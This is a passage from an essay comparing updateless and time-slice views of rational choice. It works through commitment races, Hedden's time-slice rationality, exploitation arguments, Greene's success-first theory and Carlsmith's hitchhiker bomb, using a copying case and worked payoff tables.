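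Soto is more pessimistic about relying on a prior. In *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, he argues that any prior will leave out much of a complex world, especially about other agents. Even a prior that allows for its own gaps will stop being a useful guide long before the agent knows enough to make a permanent commitment. Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can respond to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but thinks the difficult part is deciding in advance which discoveries may influence the agent's actions, since a poor prior may lead it to ignore something useful.

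An agent can be tempted to ignore information because responding to other agents gives them power over what it does. Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide, and each is either firm or flexible.

| | Other is firm | Other is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is firm | 0 each | 8 for the agent, 2 for the other |
| Agent is flexible | 2 for the agent, 8 for the other | 5 each |

An agent that waits to see what the other does will be flexible if the other is firm, because it then gets 2 instead of 0. Another agent that can predict this will be firm and get 8. This gives an agent a reason to commit to being firm before it learns anything about the other. If it thinks the other will be flexible with probability *y*, being firm is worth 8*y* and being flexible is worth 2 + 3*y*, so it commits when *y* is above 0.4. Two agents who both put *y* at 0.5 will both commit and get nothing.

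This is called a commitment race. Dai points out that it extends into logical time, the order in which agents work things out. An agent can learn about its rival just by thinking about what the rival would do, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought very much. Ordinary binding has the same danger, but an agent that treats its earliest beliefs as final may commit itself without ever looking for a device to bind it.

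One commenter replies to Soto that updatelessness should solve this problem, since a good policy would take the danger of a race into account. An agent might, for example, always offer an equal split and accept a demand for 8 only 60 per cent of the time. The other agent would then expect 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 units from demanding 8 and 5 from accepting the equal split, so it would do better to accept. With this policy, the first agent loses 0.8 units on average whenever the other demands 8 anyway. The policy works only if the other agent foresees it, and two agents who disagree about what counts as a fair split could still end up with nothing.

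Kosoy is developing a theory in which agents first demand the best outcome they can imagine, then gradually lower their demands. If two agents do this at about the same pace, they reach an outcome that neither could improve on without making the other worse off. If their paces differ too much, they may both defect in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent's pace depends partly on its prior, and an agent that lowers its demands slowly can do better against one that lowers them quickly.

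She considers this progress and thinks the intuition behind updateless decision theory is largely right. She also argues that no way of deciding can do best against every opponent. In a game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, any sensible driver will swerve to avoid a rock, and two identical drivers can't both win. Dai is unsure whether the theory is on the right track and considers most of its problems wide open. For example, a causal decision theorist surrounded by cooperators would do worse by becoming a cooperator. Kosoy expects the choice of prior to remain subjective, with different priors doing better in different worlds, whereas Dai would find an arbitrary choice unsatisfying.

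## The case for acting on what one now knows

Resolute and updateless choosers both give because of how things looked before the copying. But the chooser now knows which copy it is and cares only about itself, and it gets 1 unit by keeping and nothing by giving. One can hold that a chooser who keeps makes no mistake, even though the original was right to hope that the chooser would give.

### An earlier self as another agent

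In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden defends a theory of rationality that supports this view. He argues that, for judging whether someone is rational, the relation between a person's selves at two times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. On his account, what you ought to believe now does not depend directly on what you believed before, and your beliefs about your own past or future attitudes count in the same way as your beliefs about other people's. The past matters only through its effects on your present state of mind, such as what you remember.

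One of Hedden's arguments uses a duplication much like the copying case. A teleporter scans a woman in New York, vaporises her body and builds two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the woman who stepped in. But we can work out what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe without settling this, because that depends only on her evidence. Hedden concludes that principles of rationality should not refer to personal identity.

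That paper is about belief, but Hedden's *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013) applies the same idea to series of choices. If he is right, the chooser has no special reason to follow the original's plan. Its memory of the plan is evidence of what the original wanted, but a letter from a stranger could be the same kind of evidence.

One objection to the theory is that it excuses people who change their minds for no reason. Hedden imagines a physicist who adopts a different interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without learning anything new. He replies that any body of evidence supports only one state of belief, so the physicist's beliefs cannot all fit the evidence. Someone who always believes what the evidence supports will therefore have fairly stable beliefs without a separate rule requiring it. Many philosophers deny that a body of evidence always supports only one state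 of belief. Even if they are wrong, the argument doesn't extend to desires, because the chooser's evidence does not determine which copy it should care about.

Other critics want norms of rationality that apply over time. Podgorski (2016), at the opposite extreme from Hedden, holds that all such norms do. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one, a norm to fill in the details of one's partial plans. For example, someone who has decided to spend the summer in Italy should at some point decide how to get there. But the plan to give has no details left to fill in, so showing that the chooser must give would require a stronger rule, one against dropping a plan when one's aims have changed.

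### Intending and binding

DiGiovanni treats the self who plans and the self who acts as two decision-makers, who may need to coordinate like any other two agents. The planning self can bind the acting self if it has the means, but intending an act is not enough. DiGiovanni compares such an intention to announcing support for a social norm, which does not oblige other people to follow it.

DiGiovanni argues that intentions can still bind, even though people always act at least a moment after forming them. Normally, on this account, either nothing relevant changes in between, or the intention itself produces the behaviour and leaves nothing to decide. The chooser, by contrast, has learned something important and still has a decision to make.

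DiGiovanni thinks that when people get their later selves to do unpleasant things, they usually succeed by changing how the later self will feel. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who has promised to keep a secret may feel guilty about revealing it. In the copying case too, the chooser would prefer to give if breaking the original's promise would make it feel guilty enough to outweigh 1 unit of pleasure. But then its preference would not have reversed, and the purely selfish chooser in Dai's example feels no such guilt.

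The original might still expect the chooser to give because giving is rational, but that assumes what is in dispute. Defenders of policies often add that rationality is about winning, but DiGiovanni asks from whose perspective one should judge who wins. A policy of leaving the small box in transparent Newcomb makes the most money from the perspective of someone who doesn't yet know what the boxes contain, but the person looking at them does know. That person at least wants the same thing as the self who made the plan, whereas the chooser doesn't want what the original wants.

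DiGiovanni can make this argument without accepting causal decision theory. If both copies have a choice, each may still give, because its choice is evidence of what the other will do.

### What the original can still do

An original who expects the chooser to keep has good reason to look for a way to bind it. A device that hands over the 2 units automatically raises the original's prospects from 0.5 units to 1, so binding is worth up to 0.5 units beforehand. If the chance of becoming the chooser is *p*, it is worth

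2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*,

which is 1.7 units when *p* is 0.1 and nothing when *p* is 2/3. A device that works with probability *r* is worth *r* times as much.

One can calculate an intention's value in the same way. If a sincere resolution would make the chooser give one time in ten, it is worth 0.05 units in the standard case, not 0.5. DiGiovanni suspects that people systematically overestimate what their intentions can achieve, and this can leave them worse off. Suppose somebody offers the original 0.8 units to stay out of the machine. An original who is sure that the chooser will give expects 1 unit from going in, and turns the offer down. If the chooser then keeps, the original has given up 0.8 units for an expected 0.5.

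If nothing can bind the chooser to give, the original should expect the chooser to keep and should value the copying at 0.5. Neither of them could have reached the better result alone, because the original could not give and the chooser had no reason to.

The original may also have reason to change its own beliefs. If it could convince itself that updateless choice is rational, and that policies should count both copies equally, the chooser would inherit these beliefs and give. DiGiovanni accepts that doing this beforehand could be sensible. Time-slice rationality is a standard for judging decisions, and someone might do better by that standard if they did not believe in it.

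However, this justifies the belief only where an earlier self would gain from it. DiGiovanni points out that people also appeal to updateless choice where no such self existed. For example, nobody could have wondered, before existing, whether they would exist, or wanted to bind the person they might become.

### Whose loss is it?

A common argument against people whose judgements shift over time is that a bookmaker could exploit them. Hedden gives an example, retold here as a horse race. On Monday, a woman thinks there is an even chance of rain on Tuesday, and that a certain horse has a 75 per cent chance of winning if it rains. But if it does rain, she will put the horse's chance at only 65 per cent, although she will have learned nothing else. The bookmaker offers her the first two bets below on Monday, with a cent for accepting. If it rains, he offers her the third on Tuesday, with another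 cent for accepting.

| | Rain, horse wins | Rain, horse loses | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Second bet | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Third bet | −$35 | +$65 | Not offered |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each offer looks fair to her when it comes, so she accepts it for the extra cent. She loses $5, less a cent or two, whatever happens.

Hedden compares the agent's two selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers to take its own bets, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Most people accept that two prisoners can do badly without either being irrational. The argument from exploitation assumes that this cannot happen between two selves of one person, and Hedden rejects that assumption.

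The numbers support his reading. By her Monday beliefs, the third bet loses an average of $10 if it rains, and so an average of $5 before she knows the weather. The first two bets are fair, and only turn this average loss into a certain one. Refusing them on Monday would not help her, but she would pay nearly $5 to stop her Tuesday self from betting. By Hedden's own standard, her beliefs on one of those days must be mistaken, because her Monday and Tuesday beliefs cannot both fit her evidence. But she would have made that mistake even if nobody had offered her a bet.

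A person can also make a foreseeably worse series of choices without changing their aims or their beliefs about the world. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. There is an empty transparent box and an opaque box, in which a predictor has put $100 if it expected the person to take only that box. After choosing, the person must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

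| What the person does | If the predictor expected one box | If the predictor expected two |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, bets that the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Takes both boxes, bets that the prediction was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The second series pays $50 more in either column. Yet a causal decision theorist who trusts the predictor may choose the first, because after taking either one box or both, they will think the prediction was probably right and bet accordingly. Ahmed takes this as an objection to causal decision theory. Schwarz replies that people control only their present choice and should treat their future acts like those of another agent. If a series of choices were irrational whenever another series would have paid more, then any two prisoners who both defect would be irrational too.

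The woman at the races and the person with the boxes each lose money that all their selves wanted. DiGiovanni defines a sure loss over time as a series of acts that is certain to make things worse by values the two selves share. The chooser who keeps the 1 unit causes no such loss. The other copy misses out on 2 units, so the copies together get less than they could have, but neither is trying to maximise the total.

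A dealer could still turn the copying case into a loss for everyone. Suppose the dealer sells the original a binding device for 0.4 units, then offers to switch it off for 0.9 units once the chooser knows its position. The chooser accepts, because switching it off lets the chooser keep 1 unit. The table counts the original's payment against both copies.

| | Chooser | Other copy |
|---|---|---|
| No dealer | 1 | 0 |
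| Device stays on | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Chooser pays to switch it off | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Both copies end up worse off than if the original had never met the dealer. But this happens only if the original fails to foresee the second offer. An original who foresees it will expect the device to reduce the value of the copying from 0.5 to 0.05 units, even before subtracting the device's price, and will refuse to buy it. DiGiovanni makes the same general point, that an earlier self can turn down an attractive offer because it predicts what its later self will do.

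### Rational people who can't bind themselves

Eve eats every piece of Satan's apple even if she knows that she will lose her place in Eden as a result. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend her by replacing her with an infinite team of advisers. Each adviser sits in a separate cubicle, decides about one piece, and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 knows that his decision won't affect anyone else's, so he does best for her by recommending that she eat piece 37. All the others reason in the same way, so Eve eats every piece and loses her place in Eden, although none of her advisers has made a mistake.

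This is why they blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not her reasoning. They also deny that a series of choices can be irrational when each choice in it is rational. People make decisions one at a time, and a rule about the whole series would not motivate them at any particular moment. They still think plans can be useful. If forming an intention would make someone more likely to act well later, it would be irrational not to form it.

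*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* uses the apple to question arguments from exploitation in general. Someone in Eve's position can lose money through a series of trades, as can a person with circular preferences, even though Eve's preferences have no obvious defect. The paper concludes that such arguments are invalid if binding and similar remedies fail.

Meacham objects that blaming the inability to bind oneself would excuse too much. For example, a man in the desert knows that Death is waiting in one of two cities and has almost certainly predicted which one he will go to. Each city is an hour's walk away. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will then eat anyone still in the desert. If the man follows causal decision theory, he walks towards one city until he starts to expect Death there, then turns back towards the other. He wanders around hungry and thirsty for four extra hours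 before he has to settle on a city.

If he could have bound himself, he would have gone straight to one city. Meacham replies, as with Eve, that this would have been a different situation. Knowing everything would also have helped him, but nobody would excuse a theory's bad advice for that reason. The inability to bind oneself excuses a theory only if no other theory could have avoided the bad result without binding, and cohesive decision theory avoids it in Eve's case.

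This objection is convincing in the cases of Eve and the man in the desert, who do badly by standards they hold throughout. It is weaker against the chooser, who ends up with 1 unit instead of none. That result is bad only from the point of view of the original or the other copy.

### Do people who keep to policies end up richer?

A different argument for keeping to policies is based on how well people who follow them do. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, considers people who always choose the option with the greatest expected value at the time. They do worse than others when somebody can reliably predict their choices and rewards people according to that prediction. Earlier writers had attributed this to the visibility of these people's beliefs, dispositions or intentions. Greene replies that, in Parfit's hitchhiker case, the driver cares about these only as clues to whether the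 hitchhiker will pay.

People can also make such predictions about themselves. In one of Greene's examples, someone who can't face running four laps of a park tries to get started by promising themselves they will run only three. But if they can tell that they will judge a fourth worthwhile after the third, the promise no longer motivates them, and they don't run at all.

Greene's solution is to follow the plan that had the greatest expected value at the beginning. This solution rests on a general view of practical rationality as a kind of reliability. Just as a good way of forming beliefs tends to produce true ones, a good way of making decisions tends to produce what the person values, given what they believe. Greene considers looking only at the present a bias that makes people less successful, though it may seem natural.

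Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that getting rich in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate evidential decision theory, because its followers' success does not generalise to other problems. They lose an average of $7 on the baseball bets, for example.

DiGiovanni's question about perspective applies here too. Suppose, as in Greene's version, that the driver rescues 90 per cent of the travellers who would pay and 10 per cent of those who wouldn't. If a rescue is worth $10,000 and the reward is $100, the average gains are as follows.

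| Travellers included | Those who would pay | Those who would not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stranded in the desert | $8,910 | $1,000 |
| Only those who reach the city | $9,900 | $10,000 |

Those who would pay do far better in the first row, but everyone deciding whether to pay is in the second. Anyone who treats the first row as the measure of success has already chosen the ex ante viewpoint. Greene could fairly reply that the second row leaves out the travellers the driver abandoned because they would not have paid. Someone who wants to know which kind of traveller to be should certainly look at the first row, but it's less clear that someone already in the city should.

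In the copying case, the argument from success is weaker still, because the person who gives is not the person who benefits. A chooser who gives can't challenge one who keeps with "why aren't you rich?", because the one who keeps is richer. A policy of giving does better only when outcomes are averaged over both copies, which the original did but the chooser no longer does.

Greene suggests that, apart from cases involving infinities, people who maximise expected value at the time of decision do worse only when somebody predicts them. Nobody predicts the chooser in Dai's example, yet judged beforehand, a policy of keeping is worth only half as much as a policy of giving. The two claims are compatible because Greene's theory takes a person's goals as given. Selfish copies have different goals from their original, so one has to decide whose goals matter before comparing how well the policies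 do.

### Carlsmith's bomb

DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's challenge about Parfit's hitchhiker. Carlsmith says that in the desert he would be willing to set up an expensive device to guarantee payment, such as a bomb that would blow off one of his arms in the city if he didn't pay the driver. He asks why, if that would be worthwhile, he shouldn't skip the bomb and simply pay.

DiGiovanni answers with another scene in the city, where the traveller and the driver meet the traveller's mother. She values the traveller's survival as much as the traveller does. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. DiGiovanni thinks that asking why the traveller doesn't simply pay is like asking why the mother doesn't simply burn the money. She is glad that her child is alive, but burning $5 now would do nothing to bring that about. Unlike a bomb, the traveller's earlier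 wish to be someone who pays would not change what the traveller has reason to do in the city.

The comparison leaves out an important detail, which is that the driver rescued the traveller because of what the traveller would do, not because of what the mother would do. But if the driver had stopped only because he foresaw that the mother would burn the $5, DiGiovanni's view would still imply that she has no reason to burn it once the traveller is safe. This version of the story also avoids the distraction of gratitude. Many people feel that the traveller owes the driver the reward, but gratitude gives the mother little reason to burn her money, since nobody gains from it. Someone who still thinks she should burn it must either value keeping to the policy for its own sake or judge her act from a time when it could have made a difference.

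In the copying case, Carlsmith's question becomes why the original should spend 0.4 units on a binding device when the chooser could give without one. The original would prefer that, since its prospects would then be worth 1 unit instead of 0.6. But only the chooser can give, and by then giving can't save the 0.4 units, because the original has already either spent them or kept them.
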